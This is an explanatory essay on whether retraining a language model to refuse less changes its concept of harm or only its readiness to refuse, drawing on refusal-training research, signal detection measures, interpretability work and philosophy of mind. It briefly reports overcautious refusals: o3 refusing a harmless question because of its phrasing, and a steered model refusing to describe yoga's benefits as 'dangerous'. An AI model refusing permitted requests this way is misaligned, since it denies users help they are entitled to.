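# Whether a learned harm concept can be distinguished from a disposition to refuse

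## What a model learns when it is trained to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose developers have trained them to help with most requests and to refuse some, chiefly those where helping could hurt someone. If a new version of an assistant refuses less than the previous one, it may count fewer things as harmful, or it may count the same things as harmful and refuse them less readily. Whether some fact about the network makes one of these descriptions right and the other wrong depends partly on how the network works and partly on what it takes for a system to have a concept of harm at all.

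### How a model comes by the word, and by the refusals

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers run the network over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Nobody gives it a definition of "harm", but the word appears in drug leaflets, criminal statutes, product warnings, apologies and idioms like "no harm done". To predict such text well, the network has to learn which acts writers call harmful and what they think follows from the label, such as blame or compensation. It also has to learn how writers disagree, so that it can continue both a text that treats a lock-picking tutorial as help for burglars and one that treats it as a hobby. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to use the word as a great many people use it, but does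 not guarantee that it learns a single line between the harmful and the harmless.

This competence does not make the model reluctant to produce harmful text. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues the text it is given, whether or not that text is harmful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) therefore tests base models by giving them the beginning of a harmful prompt and checking whether they complete it. The paper's standard recipe adds refusal examples later, during instruction tuning. Developers can also include safety material in pretraining, and the paper studies when they should.

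The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the network on example conversations. Reinforcement learning comes next. The network produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for two generations of model. For the older one, o3, the fine-tuning examples came from a reasoning model that had the relevant safety policy in its prompt. The developers kept that model's reasoning and answer, removed the policy from the prompt, and trained on the result, so that the new model learned to reason about the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded o3 according to whether it had correctly refused.

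The outcome depended on wording. o3 fully answered a terse technical question about firing a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same question began with "Tell me how to". In its written reasoning on the refused version, o3 went from "dangerous instructions" to "disallowed content" to "we must refuse".

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward. One grader scores how helpful a response is, *h*, and another scores how well it keeps to the safety policy, *s*, each between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

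r = h × s

For a borderline request, a complete answer that includes risky detail might score h = 0.9 and s = 0.3, for a reward of 0.27 (the numbers here are invented for illustration). A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the risky detail might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for the highest reward, 0.6. This kind of training pushes the model to partly help with borderline requests rather than refuse them.

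OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind *s*. The earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything that sought or too closely resembled advice or instructions. The later policy forbids responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so it allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. Both graders use only the prompt and the final response, so two networks that give the same responses get the same reward, even if their internal computations differ. The reward therefore does not determine whether a model that now helps more has changed how it classifies requests or only how it responds after classifying them.

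### Harmful, disallowed, and to be refused

Refusal training labels each request as either safe, so the model should comply, or unsafe, so it should refuse. This single label combines three properties. A request is harmful if answering it would be likely to hurt someone, disallowed if a written policy forbids the answer, and a request to refuse if the developer wants the model to decline. Easy cases, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, have all three properties, so distinguishing them requires less typical cases that have only one or two.

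OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes several cases in which whether a request is harmful doesn't determine whether the model should refuse it. The model should decline to reproduce the full lyrics of a copyrighted song, although hardly anyone would call them dangerous. It should translate "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" into German on request, because of an exception for transforming text the user has supplied, which covers even some output the model would otherwise have to withhold. Spam and scams are harmful and OpenAI's usage policies forbid them, but the company deals with them mainly outside the model, reasoning that the harm lies in how people use the text after the model has written it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds the example of a business plan for a tobacco company. Tobacco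 does a great deal of harm, but no rule forbids the plan, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the venture.

OpenAI says a model should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, with a short safety note, when a user only asks for the volume, but should decline when the user asks for it as help with building the bomb. The answer is 4π/3 cubic metres in both cases, and any school textbook has the formula, so the harm the answer would do can hardly explain the difference. OpenAI's reason for refusing is instead that helping after a user has declared illicit intent would be "an implicit endorsement" of that intent.

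OpenAI has since replaced that version of the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the cases above probably still reflect how the company thinks.

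Developers can measure whether a response breaks a policy separately from how harmful it is. Yuan and colleagues had one automated grader check responses against the policy and another, which did not see the policy, rate how much harm they could do. They also asked human reviewers to judge safety by their own standards. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the policy-blind grader put 85.3% of GPT-5's policy-breaking responses and 57.3% of o3's in the two lowest of four harm levels. Many responses that broke the policy were therefore rated as not very harmful.

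A model trained on refusals could have learned to respond to any of the three properties, or to some blend of them. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't establish that the model's idea of harm has changed. Retraining a model to provide song lyrics, for example, would reduce its refusals without suggesting any such change.

### Two stories about lock-picking

A model's harm concept is whatever in the model sorts things as harmful or not harmful. This definition leaves open what kind of thing does the sorting, because that is in dispute. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, and the concept boundary is the line between what the model classifies as harmful and everything else. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. A model's disposition to refuse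 is its tendency to decline requests of a given kind under given conditions.

Suppose that a model assigns each request a harm score, an internal estimate of how harmful the request is, and refuses whenever the score exceeds a refusal threshold. Both the score and the threshold are hypothetical, and researchers infer them, if at all, from the refusals they observe and from measurements inside the network.

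Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, and a model calls anything that scores above 4 harmful and refuses to provide it. Instructions for picking a lock score 5, so the model calls them harmful and refuses to give them. Its developers then train it further, rewarding it for helping with borderline requests, which are those near the concept boundary on which careful judges disagree. After this training, the model explains how to pick a lock.

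In Story A, the refusal threshold has risen to 6. Lock-picking still scores 5 and still counts as harmful, but the model now helps with it. In Story B, the threshold has stayed at 4 and every score has fallen by 2. Lock-picking now scores 3 and no longer counts as harmful.

| | Before | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score of lock-picking instructions | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Counts as harmful above | 4 | 4 | 4 |
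| Refuses above | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lock-picking counts as harmful | yes | yes | no |
| Model refuses to explain lock-picking | yes | no | no |

The two stories also agree on requests that aren't about lock-picking. Let *x* be the score a request had before the extra training. In Story A the model refuses when x > 6. In Story B it refuses when x − 2 > 4, which is the same condition. Both models refuse to plan a burglary of a particular house, which had an old score of 8, and both answer a question about how the pins in a lock work, which had an old score of 2. However many requests we test, the two models will refuse the same ones.

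Real models are more complicated than the simple version. They may refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on the next, and a model trained as GPT-5 was can also give a partial answer. The difficulty remains, but it is easier to see without these complications.

### Two numbers for a pattern of refusals

Researchers who want more than a raw refusal rate often borrow from signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two kinds of stimulus apart from how ready they are to give one answer rather than the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA, for "false alarms", the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

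d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.90) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity, and a higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The criterion c measures readiness to refuse, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

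The formulas assume that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The amounts for harmless requests form one bell curve, and those for harmful requests form another of the same width further to the right. If we measure in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two peaks, the peaks lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2, and the cut-off lies at c. The share of harmful requests beyond the cut-off gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of harmless ones gives z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

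Suppose a model at first refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Since z(0.90) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.20) ≈ −0.84, d′ is about 2.12 and c about −0.22. After further training, it refuses 75 of the harmful requests and 7 of the harmless ones. Since z(0.75) ≈ 0.67 and z(0.07) ≈ −1.48, d′ is now about 2.15 and c about 0.40. The model handles 168 of the 200 requests correctly, down from 170. Its refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but it is much less ready to refuse.

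The measure c gives the position of the cut-off relative to the two curves, so it rises just as much if the curves shift down as if the cut-off moves up. This result therefore doesn't establish Story A. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that their analysis does not directly measure a model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

Two details of their method also affect what the numbers mean. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" come from the people who built the test sets, so d′ measures agreement with those people's line and not with any line of the model's own. And only an outright refusal counts as a refusal, while a clarifying question or a safe partial answer goes in with the non-refusals. A model that switched from refusing dangerous requests to answering them with harmless generalities would show a falling H without having given anyone dangerous help. (When a model refuses all the requests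 of one kind, or none, z becomes infinite. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth adopt, adds half a refusal to the count of refusals and one to the number of requests.)

### Looking inside the network

Evidence can come from inside a network as well as from its behaviour. As the network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. Four tools are common in this research.

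Researchers fit a probe, which is a simple classifier, to a model's activations to test what information the activations contain. If the probe correctly sorts new requests into harmful and harmless, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two, but the model may not use it.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 chat models by subtracting the average activations over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones.

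Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs, to see how the output changes. Arditi and colleagues steered a model while asking it for the physical benefits of yoga, and it refused on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one request into a run on another. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, those activations help cause the difference between the two outputs.

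Results like the yoga case are hard to interpret because the models also refuse most of the harmful instructions that went into the average. A direction found this way might therefore track harmfulness, refusal, or both. The steered model output the claim that yoga is harmful. It may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have produced the kind of sentence that refusals usually contain.

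These tools can also help show which stages of training produce moral content and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate versions, at 25 points in its training. A probe could read moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy at every point. The directions that carry this content had nearly settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later training did not change them. The refusal direction in the finished model, however, had a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. This is only slightly more than chance would give. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism but inherited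 most of the moral content.

This is consistent with a model that knows about harm first and learns to refuse later, which makes Story A look possible, but it does not rule out Story B. Reblitz-Richardson drew the moral content from short moral stories, fables and ethics questions rather than borderline requests. Every version of the model also passed the test perfectly, so the test was too easy to detect a small shift in the line between harmful and harmless.

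### Four answers

Whether Story A or Story B is true of a network depends on what it means to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that having a concept means being disposed to respond in certain ways. On this view, the stories differ only if the two models would respond differently to something, if not to requests then perhaps to a direct question about whether lock-picking is harmful. A related view defines a concept by its role among a system's other states, including what causes it and what it causes. If causing refusal is part of that role, even Story A may involve some change in the concept. Others identify the concept with an internal representation, a state of the network that stands for harm and could in principle be found and examined separately from the model's behavior. Some deny that there is a fact of the matter, because both descriptions may fit everything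 about the network equally well, leaving only convenience as a reason to choose between them.

The choice of view affects what a developer should conclude when a model refuses less often. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a decline in safe responses does not by itself imply that a model has lost its information about harmfulness. Unchanged refusals are also an unreliable guide to what has changed inside a model. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen1.5 models that behaved equally safely after the same safety training, and found that those with earlier exposure to harmful material generally kept hazardous concepts more accessible in their inner layers. This result concerns access to dangerous content rather than how a model distinguishes harmful from harmless, but it shows that models can behave alike while differing internally.

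Suppose the lock-picking model also screens messages for a school's website, using the same harm scores and the same boundary. In Story A, it will still flag lock-picking tutorials as harmful, and a developer can restore the old refusals just by lowering the refusal threshold to 4. In Story B, it will let the tutorials through, and lowering the refusal threshold to 2 would restore the refusals without fixing the screening.

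## The view that having the concept is being disposed to respond in certain ways

Dispositionalism is the view that to have a belief or other attitude is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. The philosophers who developed it wrote mostly about belief, but it also applies to concepts. A model that counts lock-picking instructions as harmful has something like the belief that they are harmful, and the extension of its harm concept is the set of things about which it has such a belief. For a dispositionalist, whether the model has that belief depends on how it responds across many actual and possible circumstances. The network's internal processes matter only because they produce those responses.

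### Beliefs as patterns of response

The modern form of the view goes back to Gilbert Ryle, whose best-known example, from 1949, is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone with this belief tells others about the ice, objects when they call it safe, skates warily, shudders and imagines accidents. For Ryle, to have the belief is to be prone to do all these kinds of things. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel points out that the list includes feelings and trains of thought, although Ryle has a reputation for reducing the mind to outward behaviour.

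Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in 1984, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply to AI systems. In slightly simpler words:

- An agent desires P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true, supposing its beliefs were true.
- An agent believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing P and its other beliefs were true.

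Suppose a model refuses to explain lock-picking because it believes the explanation would be harmful and wants to avoid harm. After further training, it gives the explanation. It may have lost the belief, as in Story B, or its desire to avoid harm may have weakened relative to its desire to help, as in Story A. To decide between them, we would have to see what the model does when it has a different goal. If its task is to give a school an accurate list of harmful web pages, and it still believes lock-picking tutorials are harmful, it will list them, even if it is keen to help people who ask for such tutorials.

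Many philosophers think that definitions like these are viciously circular, since each attitude appears in the definition of the other. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes the standard solution, a Ramsey sentence, which replaces "belief" and "desire" with variables and asserts that there are some states that jointly produce behaviour in the way the definitions require. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the same method if they let the variables range over the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever in the system produces them. A dispositionalist who accepts this condition admits that something inside the system produces the dispositions, but doesn't have to say what it is.

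Schwitzgebel avoids the circle by not trying to define belief in other terms. He starts from stereotypes, which are clusters of properties that people tend to associate with a thing, as they associate stripes with tigers. The stereotype of a belief is a cluster of dispositions. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and some are cognitive, such as concluding that there is something in the fridge. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

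People can also fail to act on a belief they fully hold. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer his guest any because he is stingy. The omission doesn't count against his having the belief, because his stinginess excuses it.

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel defends leaving inner workings out of an account of attitudes by imagining cases in which they don't match the dispositions. Andi's brain contains a sentence-like representation that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But if asked how tall newborn giraffes are, she would say no more than three feet, and she would be surprised to hear a zookeeper say six. Most people would deny that Andi believes giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever a brain scan showed. Schwitzgebel also imagines aliens who readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, make plans to get more of it, and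 feel pleased when they succeed. We would say that they value molybdenum over gold before we knew anything about their biology.

We can build a case like Andi's for a language model. Suppose a probe detects "harmful" in a model's activations whenever lock-picking comes up, but the model never warns anyone about it, flags it, or calls it harmful when asked. A school could not rely on this model to screen its website. People attribute beliefs largely to know what someone will do, feel and infer, and a dispositional account ties the attribution directly to those things.

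### Which of these dispositions a language model could have

Language models clearly have behavioural dispositions. They answer questions, and when they work as agents they delete files and send messages. They also have at least some cognitive dispositions. For example, a model that has called a lock-picking tutorial harmful may infer that a video of the same technique is harmful.

Phenomenal dispositions require consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, reports a strong consensus that AI systems are not yet conscious in any meaningful way, but expects it to break down. He therefore introduces the term "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, for a belief minus any conscious aspect. Applied to our example, a model has the belief* that lock-picking instructions are harmful if it meets roughly these conditions:

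- It consistently says that they are harmful when someone asks.
- It often says so when the point is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it or professes not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to its answer.
- It keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence.

None of these conditions requires refusing, so a model could stop refusing altogether and still fully have the belief*. But Schwitzgebel wrote them with facts like the capital of France in mind, and one could reasonably add a condition about action for a judgement this practical.

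Schwitzgebel found the models of March 2025 too inconsistent to meet the conditions in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then reasoned its way to the correct answer, cobalt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his verdict is out of date, but the conditions are still usable.

If models are not conscious, they are at best in-between believers on Schwitzgebel's full account, because they lack the phenomenal dispositions that are an important part of every stereotype. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts that include these dispositions "wide" and accounts that omit them "narrow". They prefer narrow accounts, arguing that we could know that aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. The choice makes little difference for the lock-picking model.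 If it has no conscious experiences, it has none before the training or in either story, so experiences can't distinguish Story A from Story B.

### One response or many

The simplest way to apply dispositionalism to harm is to identify the harm concept with the disposition to refuse. On this single-response version, the concept's extension is the set of requests the model refuses. Since the retrained model refuses the same requests in both stories, its concept has the same extension in both. A drop in refusals is itself a narrowing of the concept, so there is no further question about which of the two changed. This narrow view has some precedent. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel notes that Rudolf Carnap, Wilfrid Sellars and Ronald de Sousa were all tempted to identify believing something with being disposed to avow it, though it isn't clear that any of them fully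 gave in.

The single-response version, on which having the concept of harm is just being disposed to refuse, is wrong about easy cases. A model that follows OpenAI's rules declines to reproduce song lyrics, so this version implies that its concept of harm includes song lyrics. It also implies that a program that flags harmful pages for a school but cannot refuse anything has no concept of harm.

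The many-response version avoids these results by treating refusing as one disposition in a cluster that also includes classifying, warning, explaining and ranking. The table shows what this version implies for the two stories, assuming that the model bases all its responses on the harm score and uses the boundary of 4 for every response except refusing and ranking.

| Response to lock-picking instructions | Before | Story A | Story B |
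|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give them | yes | no | no |
| Calls them harmful when asked | yes | yes | no |
| Flags them on a school's website | yes | yes | no |
| Warns about burglary when discussing them | yes | yes | no |
| Explains, when asked, why it counts them as harmful | yes | yes | no |
| Ranks them below a burglary plan in harmfulness | yes | yes | yes |

An outside observer can now tell the stories apart. In Story A only one response has changed, while in Story B most of the pattern is gone. The ranking doesn't help, because all the scores fell by the same amount and stayed in the same order. Whether real models ever look like the column for Story A is an empirical question, and measured gaps between judging and refusing are relevant evidence.

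There is no rule for how much of the pattern has to survive for a model to still have the concept. A model might lose its warnings along with its refusals, then its explanations, until it only said "harmful" when asked. Schwitzgebel thinks the words we use for attitudes are vague, like "tall", so he would not look for the exact point at which the model lost the concept. Once enough of the pattern is gone, he thinks we should describe which dispositions the model has and which it lacks, instead of insisting on a yes or no.

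### Calling a request harmful and helping anyway

Suppose a model always says that lock-picking tutorials are harmful when asked about them. But it also writes them on request without a warning, recommends them to bored teenagers, and lets them through when it screens a website as part of a longer task. Does the model count these tutorials as harmful?

Schwitzgebel's account of people who act against what they profess suggests an answer. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely and ably argues that all races are equally intelligent. But she is more surprised by an insightful comment from a Black student than from a white one, and the same bias affects her grading. Philosophers have said that such people believe what they profess, that they believe what their behaviour suggests, that they switch between the two, or that they believe both at once. Schwitzgebel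 rejects all four descriptions. If Juliet switched between beliefs, it would be hard to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race or intelligence. Saying that she believes both is confusing until one explains in which respects she believes each, and that explanation is then enough on its own. He concludes that she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent.

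By the same reasoning, the model is an in-between case. Someone who wants to know how it will answer a questionnaire about harm can say that it counts the tutorials as harmful, while a parent who wants to know what it will give a teenager can say that it doesn't. Neither answer is right as a general description. Even if we knew every one of the model's dispositions, the best we could do would be to describe which dispositions fit each answer.

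In Story A, a milder case, the model departs from the pattern only by helping, and it may have an excuse. A locksmith who teaches an evening class can think lock-picking instructions harmful in the wrong hands and still believe that students should have them. If the training gave the model a similar reason, such as more weight on what users stand to gain, its help is like Joe's failure to offer beer and doesn't count against the belief. Schwitzgebel has no general rule for telling excuses from real departures, but he asks whether the departure stays within a narrow range of circumstances. It does in Story A, so a dispositionalist can say that the extension of the model's concept is unchanged, or almost unchanged, and reserve "in between" for models that depart from the pattern in a wider range of circumstances.

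Tamar Gendler would instead describe the hard case as two distinct states. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne illustrates Gendler's proposal with a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon, on which visitors tremble while sincerely saying that it will hold them. Gendler thinks they believe that they are safe, because their opinion would change at once if they learned otherwise. The trembling comes from what she calls an alief, an automatic or habitual pattern of response that doesn't change with evidence in this way. By analogy, the model's verdict expresses a belief that the tutorials are harmful, and its readiness to write them is an alief that training instilled without changing the extension of the model's concept.

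One way to test the proposal is to tell the model that the lock in a tutorial went out of production decades ago and that no door still has one. If Gendler's division applies, the model should stop calling the tutorial harmful, but its willingness to write the tutorial should not change.

This division is less clean in people. Marley-Payne describes a baseball fielder who runs to the right spot to catch a ball but can't say where it will land, so visual evidence guides his movements without affecting what he says. He also describes a teenager who revises his opinions about work when his friends correct him but not when his family says the same thing. Schwitzgebel adds that habits often adjust to evidence quickly, as when someone parks in a new place and walks the right way to the car without thinking. Refusals are similarly mixed. The sensitivity of OpenAI's o3 to the words "Tell me how to"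 looks like a habit, but a model that refuses once a user announces a plan to build a bomb is responding to evidence about the user.

Schwitzgebel also has a practical objection. If beliefs are what we sincerely profess, Juliet can think well of herself too easily, since she only needs the right opinions. A developer who credited a model with the right harm concept because it gave the right verdicts could be reassured just as easily.

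### Objections from representationalists

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when considering whether language models have beliefs. Representationalists think that believing something is having an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing inferences and behaviour.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), Moore and Botterill argue that most beliefs have no characteristic responses. Someone who believes that a cup contains hemlock will usually leave it alone, but Socrates believed it and drank. The belief that it is 6.30 a.m. can lead one person to get up and another to go back to sleep, and the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly ever makes anyone do anything. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are information, and that what people do with it depends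 on their other attitudes and their situation. The judgement that a tutorial is harmful seems to work the same way. It may lead an assistant to refuse to write the tutorial, a moderation tool to delete it, and a model that generates test attacks on other models to seek it out.

Schwitzgebel can reply that unusual responses belong to the pattern too. In his example, someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor, and being disposed to do so is part of finding them hideous. Moore and Botterill think that a list of responses for every possible desire would never end. That is a serious problem for stereotypes, which have to be clusters that ordinary people can recognise, but less serious for Stalnaker, whose definition doesn't need a list. On his account, refusing, deleting and seeking out the tutorial are alike in that each would serve the aims of the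 system that does it if the tutorial were harmful.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that dispositions only describe the behavior that representations explain. People pick the spades and clubs out of a deck faster than they pick out the cards that are non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. If a belief about the task is a structured representation, the extra negations explain the delay. A dispositionalist can report that people with one belief sort more slowly than people with the other, but seems unable to explain why.

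Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that representations explain the in-between cases. A mind can store a belief that some of its processes fail to access, and it can keep contradictory beliefs in separate stores. Juliet may have an egalitarian belief that guides her speech and a racist one that guides her quicker reactions. Moore and Botterill, who adopt the distinction between storage and access, say the in-between cases differ in kind. Struggling to recall an old friend's name is a failure of access, but a man who sets off towards a bridge he has just learned is closed may simply be following a habit. The model that calls tutorials harmful and writes them might be failing to access a judgement, following a habit, or holding two conflicting judgements, and calling it an in-between case doesn't identify which.

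A dispositionalist can answer that these possibilities would show up in further dispositions. A reminder to consider the possible harm might restore some refusals if the model fails to access its judgement when it writes, but it might do much less if the model has a second judgement that the tutorials are harmless. Schwitzgebel does not object to studying the mechanisms behind a belief. Psychologists can look for the brain processes that make someone an extravert, but being an extravert still consists in how the person acts and feels. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he argues that representationalists commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of the mind and must explain which specific representations govern a given behaviour. When a model refuses to explain lock-picking, for example, the cause might be a representation of the instructions as harmful, as useful to burglars,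 or as against policy.

This last reply may be weaker for language models than for people, because researchers can record and alter everything that happens in a network. Schwitzgebel himself allowed in 2002 that advanced neuroscience might one day find a specific neural basis for each belief and make his approach obsolete. (Saul Kripke raised a separate objection, that people are also disposed to make mistakes and so their dispositions can't settle what they mean, which has led some philosophers to doubt that there is any fact of the matter.)

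### Lower scores or higher cut-offs

Under the many-response version, the concept differs between Story A and Story B, but not between Story B and Story C. In Story C, lock-picking keeps its score of 5 and training raises every cut-off by 2, so the model now refuses, flags, warns and says "harmful" only when a score is above 6. In Story B, the scores fall by 2 instead. The models in Stories B and C give the same responses to everything, including direct questions about harm.

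A dispositionalist would say that the models in Stories B and C have the same harm concept, and that its extension has shrunk by the same amount in both. A representationalist who identifies the concept with whatever carries the score would say that the concept changed in Story B, but that only the readout changed in Story C. The readout is the step that turns something represented inside a model into an answer or an act.

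The difference could matter to a developer, because the two networks might respond differently to more training. A dispositionalist could try to count this as a difference in the networks' present dispositions, but such dispositions probably don't belong to the stereotype, because hardly anyone who asks whether a model considers lock-picking harmful wants to know what it would say after more training.

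## The view that a concept is defined by its role among other states

Functionalists, like dispositionalists, hold that having a concept depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, but they think what happens between input and output also matters. On their view, a model's harm concept is whatever state has the right causes, combines with other states in the right inferences, and contributes to the right range of outputs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to grasp a content is to be prepared to make certain inferences.

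The two views disagree about a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses intelligently by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses this example to discuss whether language models merely memorize. With the right database, the machine would match the lock-picking model response for response, so someone who counts only responses must credit it with the same harm concept. A functionalist can deny that it has the concept, because the database has a separate entry for every exchange and no single state explains why the machine refuses, flags and warns about the same things.

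Language models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they are not such machines. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models can learn the roles of concepts from text, because people use those concepts when they write, which makes text good evidence of how they relate. They point out that "justice" has a meaning although it has no clear referent. Millière and Buckner reply that it remains unclear whether correlations learned by predicting words amount to real inferential roles or only simulate them.

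### The harm state in the lock-picking model

In the lock-picking model, the harm state has these causes and effects:

- The words of the request, the earlier conversation and what the model has learned about locks and burglars together set the state. Lock-picking instructions set it to 5.
- Together with other information, the state leads to further conclusions, for example that a householder may lose property and that whoever gave the instructions shares the blame.
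- The state contributes to the answer when someone asks whether the instructions are harmful, to the flag on the school's website, and to warnings.
- It also contributes to refusals, but only in combination with a threshold, the benefit the model expects from helping, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation.

The last item can be written as a rule. The model refuses when

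h > t + b + s

where *h* is the harm score, *t* is a base level, *b* is an allowance for expected benefit, and *s* is an adjustment for the system prompt. The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. With t = 4 and no adjustments, the model refuses to explain lock-picking. If a locksmiths' college uses a system prompt that sets *s* to 2, the threshold rises to 6 and the model teaches its students to pick locks. It still scores the instructions at 5, and it still refuses to give them to everyone else. Story A describes the same change, except that training produces it by raising *t*.

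Functionalism can therefore separate Story A from Story B, but it can't, on its own, separate Story B from Story C, in which the scores stay the same and every cut-off rises by 2. Adding 2 to every score and cut-off in Story B gives Story C, and each state keeps its causes and effects. If causes and effects are all that define a state, Stories B and C are two ways of numbering the same network. To tell them apart, we have to identify a score of 5 by something else, such as the activations that carry it.

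### If every link counts

The main difficulty for functionalism is saying which causes and effects belong to the role. Block (1998), in *Holism*, gives the example of two people whose pains differ only in that one says "damn" and the other says "darn". The difference can matter mentally, since someone might have a policy of saying one and not the other. If a definition of pain has to mention every such difference, the two people's pains are different states, and their desires to avoid pain and every belief that interacts with those desires are different too. The view that a concept depends on all its connections is called holism.

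For a holist, the link from "harmful" to "decline" is one of those that define the harm concept. Raising the refusal threshold alters that link, so the model in Story A has a new concept, as does the model in Story B, and a holist can't distinguish the two stories. It is also hard for a holist to say that the concept's extension has changed, because that requires the same concept to exist before and after training. Even a software update that changed only the wording of the model's warnings would replace its harm concept.

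Holism also makes changing one's mind puzzling. In Block's example, someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. This changes what the person infers from the sentence, so on a holist view its meaning is not quite the same as before. Some holists accept that there is no real difference between changing a meaning and changing a belief. In Story B, the model may have learned that burglars rarely read tutorials, or it may now use a narrower notion of harm. Both are natural readings, but these holists would not distinguish them. For a developer who wants to know what the model now counts as harmful, the concept's boundary has moved on either reading.

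Another response is to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. The concept in Story A would then be very similar to the original, since most of its links are intact. Block, who has defended this idea, concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate to one another. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) argues that holism has problems in principle but can avoid them in practice.

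David Lewis proposed that a state need only fit most of a role. Suppose three links matter for harm: "so someone is likely to be worse off", "so whoever helps shares the blame", and "so decline". A state counts as the harm state if it has any two of them. The state in Story A qualifies even if we treat its link to declining as broken. But Block warns that the looser a definition is, the more likely several things are to satisfy it. For example, given a request for song lyrics, a state that registers what OpenAI's rules forbid would lead to blame and refusal, though hardly anyone would be worse off. It has two of the three links, so it would also count as a harm concept.

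Two-factor theories divide meaning into an internal role, which helps to explain behaviour, and a relation to the world, which determines what a concept refers to. On such a theory, Story A slightly changes the concept's internal role and can leave its reference unchanged. This fits the lock-picking case well, but the theory depends on a separate account of what makes an internal state refer to harm.

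### Peacocke's possession conditions

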